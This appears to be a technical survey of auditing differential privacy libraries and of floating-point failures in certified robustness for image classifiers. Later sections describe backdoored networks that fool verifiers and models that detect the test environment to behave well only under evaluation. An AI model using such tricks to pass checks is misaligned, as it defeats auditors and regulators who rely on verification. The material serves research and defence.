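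The bound depends more on avoiding false positives than on overall accuracy. If half the targets are in the data, the attacker in this example is right 74.5% of the time. An attacker who flags 75% of the people in the data and 25% of the others is right 75% of the time, but the ratio of those two rates is only 3, so epsilon could be as low as 1.1.

An auditor has to estimate both rates by running the program many times, and small samples can give misleading estimates. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack that flags only one run and is correct. The estimated FPR is then zero, so the bound on epsilon is infinite, but two more runs could overturn that result. Auditors therefore calculate confidence intervals for both rates and use the low end for the TPR and the high end for the FPR.

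### An epsilon of 0.21 that was at least 2.79

Tramèr and colleagues audited backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer of a network instead of clipping each example's whole gradient. Its developers had published code that trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. The privacy guarantee they claimed, an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 1 in 100,000, was 30 times better than the state of the art.

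The auditors made the target record by giving an image of a digit the wrong label and drawing a checkerboard pattern in one corner. A network is unlikely to give the image that label unless it has seen the image in training. The auditors guessed that the image had been in the training data if the network's loss on it, a measure of how far its answer was from the label, was below 2.64.

"Debugging Differential Privacy" reports an attack on 200,000 networks, half trained with a particular image and half without it. The attack flagged 4,922 of the networks trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. If epsilon were 0.21, as claimed, 174 false positives would allow only about 216 true positives. Even after a generous allowance for chance, epsilon had to be above 2.79.

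Before the main experiment, the auditors tried 25 images, training 1,000 networks for each, and trained another 2,000 networks to choose the threshold of 2.64. They discarded all these networks because choosing an attack and measuring its success on the same runs would exaggerate the leak. They also note that 1,000 networks, which would take about eight hours to train on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed epsilon with 99% confidence.

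The code used the wrong sensitivity. It averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's gradient by 4,096. It then clipped the divided gradients to a maximum length C, but calculated the noise as if it had clipped them before the division. It therefore used a sensitivity of C/4,096 instead of C, which made the noise 4,096 times too small.

Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other DP programs with very similar mistakes, and suggested a simple check. A batch's total gradient is the sum of 4,096 contributions, so it can't be longer than 4,096 times the sensitivity. The published code failed this check. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the network significantly less accurate, so at least part of the method's apparent advantage had come from the missing noise.

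### Cheaper audits

Nobody can train a large model 200,000 times. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) estimates the leakage during training, which only doubles the computation. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that needs only one run, because it independently adds or leaves out each of many examples.

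One run can be enough. For example, an auditor could flip a coin for each of 1,000 examples to decide whether to include it, then have an attacker guess all 1,000 results. If epsilon is 0.5 and delta is zero, each guess has at most a 62% chance of being right, so the attacker should get at most about 620 right on average. A score of 700 would be strong evidence against the claim.

Developers can also test individual functions of a DP system. Google Research's *DP-Auditorium* is an open-source library for tests that use only a mechanism's outputs. *Robustness and testing* describes a similar test for a DP database engine. The test generates many small datasets, removes records from each to make neighbouring datasets, and runs a function repeatedly on both datasets in each pair. It then makes a histogram of each dataset's outputs and checks that no bar is higher than e^ε times the matching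 bar in the other histogram, plus δ, allowing for chance variation.

This test caught a mistake in the engine's function for averages, which divided a noisy sum by the exact count. The developers had changed the noise in the sum function to an amount that was right for sums but too small for averages, which used the same function.

### Replaying a program with the same noise

A program that adds noise in dozens of places is much harder to audit from its outputs. The attacker has to find a faint pattern in a large amount of noisy data, and a successful attack shows only that there is a bug somewhere. Cebere and colleagues argue that most bugs are in the code around the noise functions rather than in those functions themselves. Their tool, Re:cord-play, looks for such bugs by running the program twice:

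1. The first run uses dataset D. Each time the program calls a noise function, the tool records the function's name and settings, the exact value that went in, the noisy value that came out, and the state of the random number generator.
2. The second run uses a neighbouring dataset D′. When the program calls a noise function, the tool returns the noisy value from the first run and restores the random number generator to its recorded state.

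Both runs now continue with the same noisy values, so any later difference in the program's behaviour must come from the raw data. Without this step, the program might take a different path in the second run because it drew different noise.

The tool reports a bug if the program calls different noise functions, calls them in a different order, or gives them different settings. Developers can mark other values that must stay the same, such as the number of times a loop repeats. Finally, the tool checks that the exact values given to each noise function differ by no more than the declared sensitivity.

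Erb and Fitzsimons, in *Research post*, illustrate this with a program that doubles a count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. With three records, the exact value is 6 and the noisy value is 6.8. With four records, the exact value is 8. The tool returns 6.8 again, compares 8 with 6, and reports a change of 2, although the program declared a sensitivity of 1. Two runs prove the mistake without statistics.

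This method assumes that the noise functions are correct. If developers have written their own, the tool can run each one many times on the two recorded inputs and estimate its privacy loss. Erb and Fitzsimons say a few thousand samples are enough for a simple function such as Laplace noise. The tool then combines the estimates into an epsilon for the whole program.

### What the audit of 12 libraries found

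Cebere and colleagues reported 13 privacy violations in 12 libraries. Their results table marks only 12 faults, and one of those did not weaken privacy. The exact total matters little, because they stopped examining each algorithm when they found its first bug, so they could have missed others.

In SmartNoise SDK, a function for covariances (measures of how pairs of variables vary together) first limited every value to a permitted range and saved the result as "newdata". But it then calculated the covariances from "data", which held the original values. The amount of noise was right for the limited values, but a single extreme value in the original data could change the result by any amount. If someone had typed a patient's age as 4,000, the noise would not have hidden that patient's record.

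Synthcity's PrivBayes algorithm generates artificial records that resemble the real ones. Its formula for the noise scale contains the number of columns in the data minus K, a setting for how many other columns each column may depend on. If a user sets K equal to the number of columns, the scale is zero and the program releases exact values. PrivBayes also chose privately at random among several options, but then used the chosen option's exact score to decide what to do next.

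The bug in Opacus is in how it calculates the divisor for the noisy sum of gradients. It divides the number of records by the number of batches and rounds down. With a batch size of 100 and the usual settings, 1,000 records make 10 batches, so the divisor is 100. Adding one record creates an eleventh batch and lowers the divisor to 91. This makes the noise in each training step about 10% larger, which can reveal that someone joined the dataset. Cebere and colleagues consider this a violation for small datasets, and add that a similar report had gone more than two years without a fix.

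Several of the other faults were also small slips in the code:

- Diffprivlib's linear regression used a variable's lower limit twice instead of its lower and upper limits. For a variable that ranges from 0 to 100, it therefore calculated a sensitivity of zero.
- An algorithm in Private-PGM subtracted one error score from another. Replacing a person can change each score by 2 in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 4, but the program used a smaller number. The original research code had the right value.
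- MOSTLY AI's engine ran two noisy calculations on the same column and charged the privacy budget for one. It also counted values without adding noise, and used the results to decide which calculations to run.
- The dpmm library worked out the range of each column from the data unless the user supplied it, so one person with an unusually large value could change the range.
- Diffprivlib's logistic regression took its list of categories from the data. If the hospital used it to predict diagnoses, the list would reveal whether any patient had a particular rare disease.

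The fault that did not weaken privacy was in SmartNoise SQL's odometer, which tracks how much of the privacy budget an analyst has used. One of its formulas contained 1/δ where it should have contained ln(1/δ). With a delta of 1 in 100,000, that term is 100,000 instead of about 11.5. The resulting bound on privacy loss was so large that the odometer always used a simpler bound instead, which was valid but higher than necessary. Analysts would run out of budget too early, but nobody's data would leak. The audit exposed this bug because the reported epsilon was much higher than the measured one.

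Cebere and colleagues found no violations in the parts of JAX Privacy, PipelineDP, OpenDP and Google's library that they tested. They tested only a clustering algorithm from Google's library. Some algorithms in the other libraries also passed, including four of the five in Private-PGM.

According to Erb and Fitzsimons, the audits took only a few days in total, although the auditors had no inside knowledge of the libraries. The maintainers of several libraries have since agreed to add the tests to the automatic checks that run when their code changes.

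### Infinity and NaN

Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN (short for "not a number"), for undefined results such as 0/0. Checking whether NaN is greater or less than a number always gives false, so the code that limits each person's contribution can leave it unchanged. If the hospital's program replaces every temperature above 42 with 42 and every temperature below 35 with 35, it does not replace NaN. Adding anything to NaN gives NaN, so the final sum is NaN however much noise the program adds.

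*Robustness and testing* shows how an analyst could find out whether user 4217 is in the database with a query that returns 0/0 for that user and 0 for everyone else. If the answer is NaN, the user is in the database. A query that crashes the system only when it finds the user works in the same way.

Cebere and colleagues fed infinite values and NaN to ten algorithms from six libraries. Seven handled both badly, by crashing or letting NaN through to the output. Google's clustering algorithm and two algorithms that generate artificial data, one in dpmm and one in Synthcity, handled both correctly. The designers of the other seven algorithms probably never intended them to accept such values, but the DP guarantee covers every possible record. The designers should therefore have made the algorithms reject or replace these values, or stated that the guarantee did not cover them.

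### Why passing an audit is not proof

A differential privacy guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, but an audit tests only a few, so it can miss a false guarantee. If Tramèr and colleagues had chosen an image that revealed nothing, the claimed epsilon would still have been false. The covariance bug in SmartNoise shows up only if the neighbouring dataset contains a value outside the permitted range, so a test that added only patients with ordinary ages and weights would have missed it. Cebere and colleagues deliberately included extreme values, but otherwise used small random tables, typically with about 200 records.

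An auditor also has to look at the right feature of the output. Mironov's attack on Laplace noise used the last few digits of a number. A histogram hides those digits, because each bar combines a huge number of different outputs. Re:cord-play does not check the noise functions by default, so it would not detect this problem either. It also does not measure running time, and it needs to reset the random number generator, which is difficult if the bits come directly from the processor.

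The function for averages in *Robustness and testing* shows how a bug can remain after a successful test. The developers restored the larger noise, but Alex Kulesza later found that even with that noise, the published algorithm they had followed was not private, because it divides by the exact count. If the data consist of a single 0, the output is the noise alone. With two 0s, the program divides the same noise by 2, which doubles the probability density at zero. This happens whatever epsilon the user chooses, so the algorithm violates every guarantee with delta zero and an epsilon below ln 2, or about 0.69.

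More runs cannot fully solve this problem if the tester sees only outputs. Suppose a program works perfectly except that it prints the woman's record once in a trillion runs. That violates DP with delta zero for every finite epsilon, but a tester who runs it a billion times will almost certainly see nothing wrong. However many runs the tester plans, the program might have an even rarer fault. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that no finite number of runs can verify such a guarantee if the tester knows nothing about how the program works. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) reports the same limit.

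If δ is above zero, the tester can ignore faults that are rare enough, but verification still takes about 1/δ² runs per dataset. For a δ of 1 in 100,000, that is ten billion runs, and the tester would have to repeat them for an enormous number of possible datasets.

Gilbert and McMillan also proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If a tester can verify a guarantee with some number of runs per dataset, the same number is enough to tell apart two neighbouring datasets under any program that clearly violates the guarantee. A program can violate a strong guarantee and still protect people well. If the hospital claims an epsilon of 0.01 and the true value is 0.02, an observer would need a great many outputs to learn anything about one patient. The tester would need at least as many to expose the false claim, so only weak guarantees are easy to verify from outputs.

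They conclude that either the tester must accept a weaker guarantee or the program's owner must reveal more. Even an untrusted description of the program's output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Re:cord-play requires much more access, since the tester must be able to modify the program, but it can find a wrong sensitivity in two runs.

These results concern proving that a program is private. It can be far easier to show that a program is not private, especially when the fault is large, as it was in the audit of backpropagation clipping.

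### A number to exceed and a program to rerun

Tramèr and colleagues could refute the claim about backpropagation clipping because its developers had stated an epsilon and a delta. If the developers had promised only "strong privacy", the result of 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives would have been worrying, but they could have replied that it was consistent with their promise.

The auditors could also run the program as often as they liked on data they had chosen. They knew which networks had been trained on the target image, so they could count the attack's mistakes. Re:cord-play depends even more on this control, because it reruns the program with one record changed and the noise held fixed. A patient who sees only the hospital's published count can neither rerun the program nor choose its data, and a single count of 103 is consistent with almost any amount of noise. The same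 two conditions affect whether anyone can test AI safety claims in this way.

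## Randomized smoothing and the flaw it shares with differential privacy

A neural network that classifies images may give a different answer after a change to the image that a person would hardly notice. Such altered images are called adversarial examples. Researchers proposed many defences, but better attacks soon broke most of them, so some researchers looked for ways to prove that a classifier resists small changes. Randomized smoothing, one of the most widely used of these methods, grew out of differential privacy (DP) and has the same weakness in floating-point arithmetic.

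A robustness certificate for an input x is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of x, called the certified radius. An image is a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1, as does changing 100 values by 0.1 each.

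A certificate is false if the running network's prediction changes anywhere inside the certified radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports false certificates even from a verifier that uses no noise.

### Pixels as records

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that a robust classifier needs much the same property as a DP program. They treated an image as a database with pixels as its records, and called two images neighbours if they were at most a chosen distance apart. The same inequality limits both the observer in the hospital example, who sees the output and tries to work out the input, and the attacker here, who chooses the input and tries to change the output.

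Their classifier adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to the image, or to the output of the network's first layer. Later computation on the noisy values cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so the method works for networks of any size. The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest average score over many draws of the noise.

DP limits probabilities, but it also limits these averages. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Applying the DP inequality at every t shows that, for neighbouring images x and x′ and any label i,

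E[Aᵢ(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[Aᵢ(x′)] + δ,

where E[Aᵢ(x)] is the average score of label i. The winning label k therefore stays ahead on every neighbouring image if

E[Aₖ(x)] > e^(2ε) · (highest other average score) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The factor e^ε appears twice because the attacker may lower the winner's score and raise a rival's at the same time. Suppose that ε is 0.5, δ is zero, and a picture of a stop sign gets an average score of 0.8 for "stop" and at most 0.2 for any other label. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, "stop" still gets at least 0.8/1.65 = 0.48 on a neighbouring picture and no other label gets more than 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.33, so the answer cannot change.

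### A radius from a vote

This condition is correct, but it always understates the classifier's robustness. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on certified robustness, reports that the best-performing alternative calculates the worst case directly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) took this approach and dropped differential privacy from the proof.

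Their smoothed classifier runs a network on many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every value, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. For the same noise and votes, the condition Lecuyer and colleagues derived from DP gives a radius of at most about 0.28.

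To prove the formula, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. We know only that the network gives the winning answer on a share p of the original cloud. The worst possible network gives that answer exactly where the move reduces the probability density by the largest factor. This factor depends only on a point's position along the direction of the move, so the worst network has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. After the move, it gives the winning answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above one half exactly when d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

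Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used the low end of a confidence interval. The chance that a stated radius is too large is then at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their classifier gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the images they tested. At the time, no other certified defence worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

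The theorem assumes nothing about the network, which is a great advantage because nobody understands large networks well enough to check assumptions about them. It also means the certificate has to be correct even for a very strange classifier.

### A one-line classifier

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found one that breaks it. Their classifier takes a single number x and answers 1 if

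(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise, where a is 210/255, or about 0.82. With real numbers, the equation always holds, so the classifier always answers 1 and any radius is correct. In floating-point arithmetic, the two roundings can change the last digits of x.

Suppose the input is 0 and the noise is close to 0.1, so x is also close to 0.1. Doubles of that size are 2^−56 apart. Subtracting a gives about −0.72, where doubles are 2^−53 apart, so the processor rounds away the last three binary digits of x. Adding a again does not restore them, so the equation holds only if they were already zero, which happens about one time in eight. It holds less often for noise closer to zero and generally more often for noise further from it. Over all the noise, 46% of the classifier's answers are 1.

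If the input is a, the program has already added a to the noise and rounded the sum. That rounding has removed the digits that the test would remove, so the equation almost always holds.

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, all or nearly all the votes at a were for 1. From these votes, Voráček and Hein calculated a certified radius of 1.26 using a deliberately simple confidence bound; the usual bound gives 1.9. But at the point 0, only 0.82 from a, the majority answer is 0. Chance cannot explain this, because if the true share of votes for 1 were 50%, the share in a sample of 100,000 would typically differ from it by only 0.16 percentage points.

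An earlier attack on smoothing is less convincing. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked several kinds of certified classifier by searching for rounding errors near the edge of the certified radius. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result for randomized smoothing. They suspected that the attack counted narrow majorities that arose by chance, and that trying many candidates made these more likely.

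### Why noisy copies barely overlap

The proof of the radius formula compares the distributions of noisy copies of two inputs. If most copies drawn from one distribution could also have come from the other, the network's answers on the first provide information about its answers on the second. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still derives its certificates from the claim that these distributions "overlap heavily" for nearby inputs.

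In floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to a colour value can produce only some doubles, and which ones depends on the value. Mironov's attack used the same kind of gap, since a program could produce some noisy counts from 100 but not from 101. The effect is often small for a single colour value. When σ is 1 and a value is at least 5/255, Voráček and Hein could always find another value within 2/255 for which at least 1% of the noisy results were impossible.

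But even a small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If half of them are bright enough, an attacker can choose a second image so that each of these 1,536 values has at most a 99% chance of fitting it. The chance that a whole noisy copy fits the second image is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. Among 100,000 noisy copies, probably none will fit.

With real numbers, the distributions of noisy copies of the same two images would have a total variation distance of less than 0.18, so they would overlap by more than 80%. In floating-point arithmetic, they are almost completely separate. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the vote at one image from the vote at the other, unless we can show that the last digits don't affect the network's output.

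### False certificates for a thousand images

Voráček and Hein extended the trick to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They merged the categories into two classes, took 1,000 test images, and built a classifier that stores all of them. For each stored image, the classifier applies the one-line test to every colour value of the input. If every value passes for some image, the input is almost certainly a noisy copy of that image, and the classifier returns the correct class. If no stored image fits, the classifier chooses a class based only on whether the input's first colour value is above 127/255.

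With σ = 1, the standard procedure certified a radius of 3 for all 1,000 images, but each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. An attacker can make one by changing the first value by 240/255 and every other value by 1/255, for a total distance of about 0.97. The small changes stop the classifier from recognising the image, and the large change then determines its answer. Some of the changed values fall outside the range of a real picture, but the certificate covers those inputs too.

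In another experiment, random changes were enough to stop a classifier from recognising a stored image. Voráček and Hein raised 512 randomly chosen values in each test image by 1/255, which moved the image a distance of less than 0.09. At most 20% of the noisy copies of each changed image then passed the test for the original.

The construction probably stops working if some calculations use single precision and others use double precision. But a programmer can build it entirely from standard network layers, so its architecture would not look unusual.

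### Sampling the rounded image directly

An obvious repair is to round each noisy value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before it enters the network, which removes the telltale digits. However, a tiny error just before the rounding can still make a value round to the wrong multiple. Voráček and Hein estimate that with single-precision numbers this could affect about 0.3% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 14% of noisy ImageNet images, which are much larger. The program that generates the Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors, and nobody has a reliable bound on their effect.

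Their procedure avoids both problems by drawing the rounded noise directly:

1. The program uses exact arithmetic to calculate how often each multiple of 1/255 should occur as rounded Gaussian noise. It stores the results as a table of breakpoints between 0 and 2^64.
2. For each colour value, it draws a random 64-bit whole number and looks up the corresponding noise in the table.
3. It adds the noise to the image and limits the result to a fixed range. The image and the noise both consist of whole steps of 1/255, so the program can treat this as integer addition, which involves no rounding.
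4. It runs the network on the noisy image and counts the vote. If a random number falls exactly on a breakpoint, where the right noise value is uncertain, the program counts the vote against the certificate.

The radius formula still applies because the network and the rounding step together form another classifier, and the theorem covers every classifier. On the one-line example, the procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which does not reach the point at 0.82. It also no longer certifies the adversarial examples in the CIFAR-10 construction.

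The repair adds almost no time if the program uses the same 100,000 sets of noise for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image then takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Each certificate still has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the errors are no longer independent. With fresh noise for each image, the time rises to 31.7 seconds.

This works well for images because pixel values already come in fixed steps. For other data, the user can round the input to a grid, certify the rounded point, and subtract the distance between the original and rounded points from the certified radius. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) takes another approach to noise, using algorithms that turn fair coin flips into as many correct digits of a Gaussian sample as a program needs.

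### Honest models and dishonest vendors

Voráček and Hein also compared the old and new procedures on ordinary networks that other researchers had trained. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that a network classified correctly with a given certified radius differed by at most one percentage point between the two procedures. For one network at σ = 0.5, both procedures certified a radius of at least 0.5 for 50.2% of images. The results on ImageNet were very similar.

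Ordinary training therefore probably rarely produces networks that depend on the last digits of their input in this way. A company that used the old procedure to certify an ordinarily trained model probably got roughly the right radius. But the new procedure certifies a slightly different classifier, the network with a rounding step in front, so its results do not prove that the old certificates are true.

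Suppose a regulator requires certified robustness, and a dishonest vendor knows which images the regulator will test. The vendor could combine an ordinary network with a classifier that stores those images. The product would use the second classifier whenever the smoothed vote was nearly unanimous, and the ordinary network otherwise. It would receive excellent certificates during the test and behave like any other network afterwards. Voráček and Hein compare this to the car manufacturers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

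The sound procedure would defeat this trick. Keeping the test images secret would too, because the classifier has to store them in advance. But neither would stop a classifier that answers 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on, an example Voráček and Hein mention. Such a classifier can also get a false certificate, because the theorem requires each answer to be independent of earlier ones. The state attack on PINQ also used code that remembered earlier calls. A regulator can prevent this by restarting the classifier for every noisy copy, or by running the network's parameters in its own software.

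### Tampering with the noise

The sound procedure still depends on correctly generated random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) considered an attacker who controls only the random number generator, for example through a cloud provider or a software library. If the noise no longer follows the Gaussian distribution, the vote doesn't measure how the classifier behaves under Gaussian noise, but the program still puts the result into the same formula and reports the wrong radius.

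In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, a small change hidden in the generator made the reported radius up to 81 times as large as with proper noise. The radius more than doubled for 18% of the images compared and shrank for 24%. The standard randomness tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did not detect the change.

An inflated radius may still contain no adversarial example, because the true safe distance may be larger than the correctly certified radius. Dahiya and colleagues rely here on an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues, who found adversarial examples for 17% of images within 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% within twice that radius.

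In DP, the main danger is that an observer can predict the noise. Unpredictable noise can still break a robustness certificate if it has the wrong distribution. Dahiya and colleagues want stricter official tests for generators used in machine learning. Voráček and Hein recommend cryptographic generators, but these don't help if the attacker can replace the generator. A regulator who suspects the vendor would have to generate the noise independently.

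### Discarding some of the votes

Smoothing can also fail when programmers apply the theorem to an algorithm it does not describe, as happened with DP-SGD. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is not confident and count only the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the share of remaining votes into the usual formula can give a false certificate. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and 90% of the rest agree on an answer, that answer has the votes of only 9% of all the noisy copies, which is the share the theorem covers.

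In one of their examples, the input is a single number and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The system answers 0 for noisy values below −1, answers 1 for values above 1, and discards everything in between. At the input −0.1, about 57.6% of the remaining votes are for 0. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

Khilji and colleagues also found that answers changed inside such radii for a filter released by other researchers. A programmer can repair the calculation by including the discarded copies in the total when working out each label's share, which gives a radius of exactly 0.1 in the example. This corrects the mathematics but does not remove the rounding errors that Voráček and Hein exploited.

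## Verified neural networks and the networks that run

Most robustness verifiers analyse a network's parameters and try to prove that no image within a stated distance of the original gets a different answer. They don't count the network's votes on thousands of noisy copies of the image, so they avoid the faulty noise that undermined randomized smoothing. Rounding can still cause a false certificate, either in the verifier's arithmetic when it builds its proof or in the network's arithmetic when it classifies an image.

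These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. The last layer skips this replacement and produces one score for each label, and the network picks the label with the highest score. The margin is the picked label's score minus the score of a rival label. A certificate is correct if the margin over every rival stays above zero for all images within the certified radius.

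*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two standards for a verifier. A verifier is theoretically sound if its certificates are correct for the network as defined in real-number arithmetic, and practically sound if they are correct for the network as it runs, with rounding. Errors in the verifier's own arithmetic can make it theoretically unsound, but even a theoretically sound verifier can be practically unsound because of errors in the network's arithmetic.

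It also matters whether a certificate fails by accident or because an attacker made it fail. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) considers an attacker who can choose only the images and a stronger one who can also choose the network's weights. The stronger attacker is realistic if a company submits its own network for certification. Nearly all the known failures needed one of these attackers.

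### Rounding in the verifier's calculation

Some verifiers are complete, meaning they are supposed to either prove that an image is safe or find a counterexample. MIPVerify does this by turning the network into a large system of linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and passing it to a commercial solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. According to Jia and Rinard, earlier researchers had seen MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, occasionally give wrong results by accident on large benchmarks.

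Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) caused such an error on purpose in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. One neuron in their network adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a huge number such as 2^54. The 1 is the neuron's bias, which the running program adds last, so it gets the correct answer, 1. But the solver may add 1 to ω first. Doubles just above 2^54 are 4 apart, so the sum rounds back to ω, and subtracting ω leaves 0.

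The rest of the network uses this neuron as a switch. Zombori and colleagues tried 500 settings of another parameter with 17 values of ω and three solvers. Every time, MIPVerify reported that no permitted input could change the answer, although some did. They then attached the switch to a network that classifies handwritten digits, as a backdoor that changes the answer when the top left pixel is slightly above zero. That pixel is zero in every image of the dataset.

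A weight of 2^54 would make any reviewer suspicious, so the attack can instead use a chain of 50 layers with an average weight of about 2, which multiplies its input by the same amount. This version fooled the verifier in at least 95% of trials at ω = 2^54 and in all trials at larger values. Adding a tiny random change to the weights defeats this particular attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

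Jin and colleagues looked for errors in the certified radius itself, without building special networks. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies the inputs by weights w, adds a bias b, and answers according to whether the total is positive or negative. The exact distance from an input x to the nearest point where the answer changes is

R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, an adversarial example may fit into the difference. Their rounding search attack moves from x straight towards the boundary by the computed radius. It then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point inputs until one changes the answer and still counts as being inside the radius.

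The attack worked on random linear classifiers about half the time, although a correct radius would allow no successes. Some of the successes came from rounding in the attackers' own calculation of the distance between the two inputs. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on that distance instead, the success rate fell to about 5%. They also attacked a small, ordinarily trained network for handwritten digits. They found adversarial examples for 9,671 images, and the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of these images (15.8%) at the computed distance to the adversarial example. They did not repeat this test with the guaranteed upper limit, so the share of certificates that are strictly false could be much lower.

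The inputs and weights here were ordinary, but the adversarial examples lie at the very edge of the radius, where someone choosing images at random would never find them. In one case the radius was wrong only in the thirteenth decimal place.

Shortening every radius by a small constant is not enough, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers involved. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was off by about 1,000. That error is tiny relative to a radius of roughly 3 × 10^16, but it is larger than any constant that would seem reasonable for images.

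Interval arithmetic solves the problem. The program replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit, and after each operation it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The exact radius therefore lies between the two final limits, and the program reports the lower one. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded, whichever way Jin and colleagues measured the distance.

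### Correct bounds that miss the running network's answer

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier made theoretically sound by interval arithmetic is not necessarily practically sound. A presentation by the car-parts company Continental (2026) illustrates their argument with the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1.

Suppose the verifier computes 2^53 + 1 + 1 by adding the two ones first. It gets 2, then 2^53 + 2, which a double can represent exactly, so its lower and upper limits are both 2^53 + 2. Suppose the running network instead adds the ones to 2^53 one at a time. Doubles of this size are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the processor rounds it back to 2^53. The same happens with the second 1, so the network's result is 2^53. This is outside the verifier's limits, even though those limits contain the exact sum.

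A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small units, so it may add the numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor. Jia and Rinard compared five ways of calculating the same type of layer in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and found that the methods' rounding errors usually differed.

A network can also detect how a machine calculates. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which has only 24 significant binary digits and loses the 1. A neuron that calculates this sum therefore passes the rest of the network a value that depends on which format the machine uses. Similar sums reveal the order in which the machine adds numbers.

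Szász and colleagues built networks that use such detectors to switch between two behaviours. Accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when the environment changed. That is far worse than random guessing, so the second behaviour is designed to give wrong answers. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the planted behaviours.

This would suit a dishonest vendor better than the randomized smoothing trick, which required knowing the regulator's test images. Here the vendor needs to know only how the regulator's computer differs from the customers'. Nobody has to show the network a special image, because running it on a customer's computer is the trigger.

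There is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a detector, which needs two numbers of about 17 million that cancel exactly. Zombori and colleagues also point out that trained networks usually tolerate small changes to their weights, partly because training is itself a noisy process. The results show that a vendor can deceive these verifiers, but not that honest networks often change their answers when moved to another machine.

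A verifier can cover every order of addition by using wider limits. Each addition of doubles introduces an error of at most one part in 2^53. Adding 2^53, 1 and 1 takes two additions, so in any order the result must lie within about 2 of the exact sum, a range that includes both 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. Continental's presentation announces a new verifier that accounts for the order of operations, but lists it as still to be published.

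### Certificates with nothing to spare

An attacker can get a false certificate from a complete verifier without altering the network. Jia and Rinard took ordinary trained networks and gradually darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would have lost the certificate.

For such an image, the least safe neighbour within the radius has a margin barely above zero. The network's rounding errors can easily exceed that margin, because they fluctuate irregularly when a pixel changes by even a millionth. Jia and Rinard could therefore look for a false certificate by making tiny random changes to the neighbour until the running network gave a different answer. Each of the five PyTorch calculations needed its own adversarial images because each rounds differently.

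Images like this always exist. As an image changes gradually from one that the network classifies robustly into one that it classifies differently, the smallest margin within its certified radius also changes gradually, from above zero to below it. The margin must therefore pass through positive values smaller than the rounding error. A verifier that certifies every image whose exact margin stays above zero will certify some of these images wrongly.

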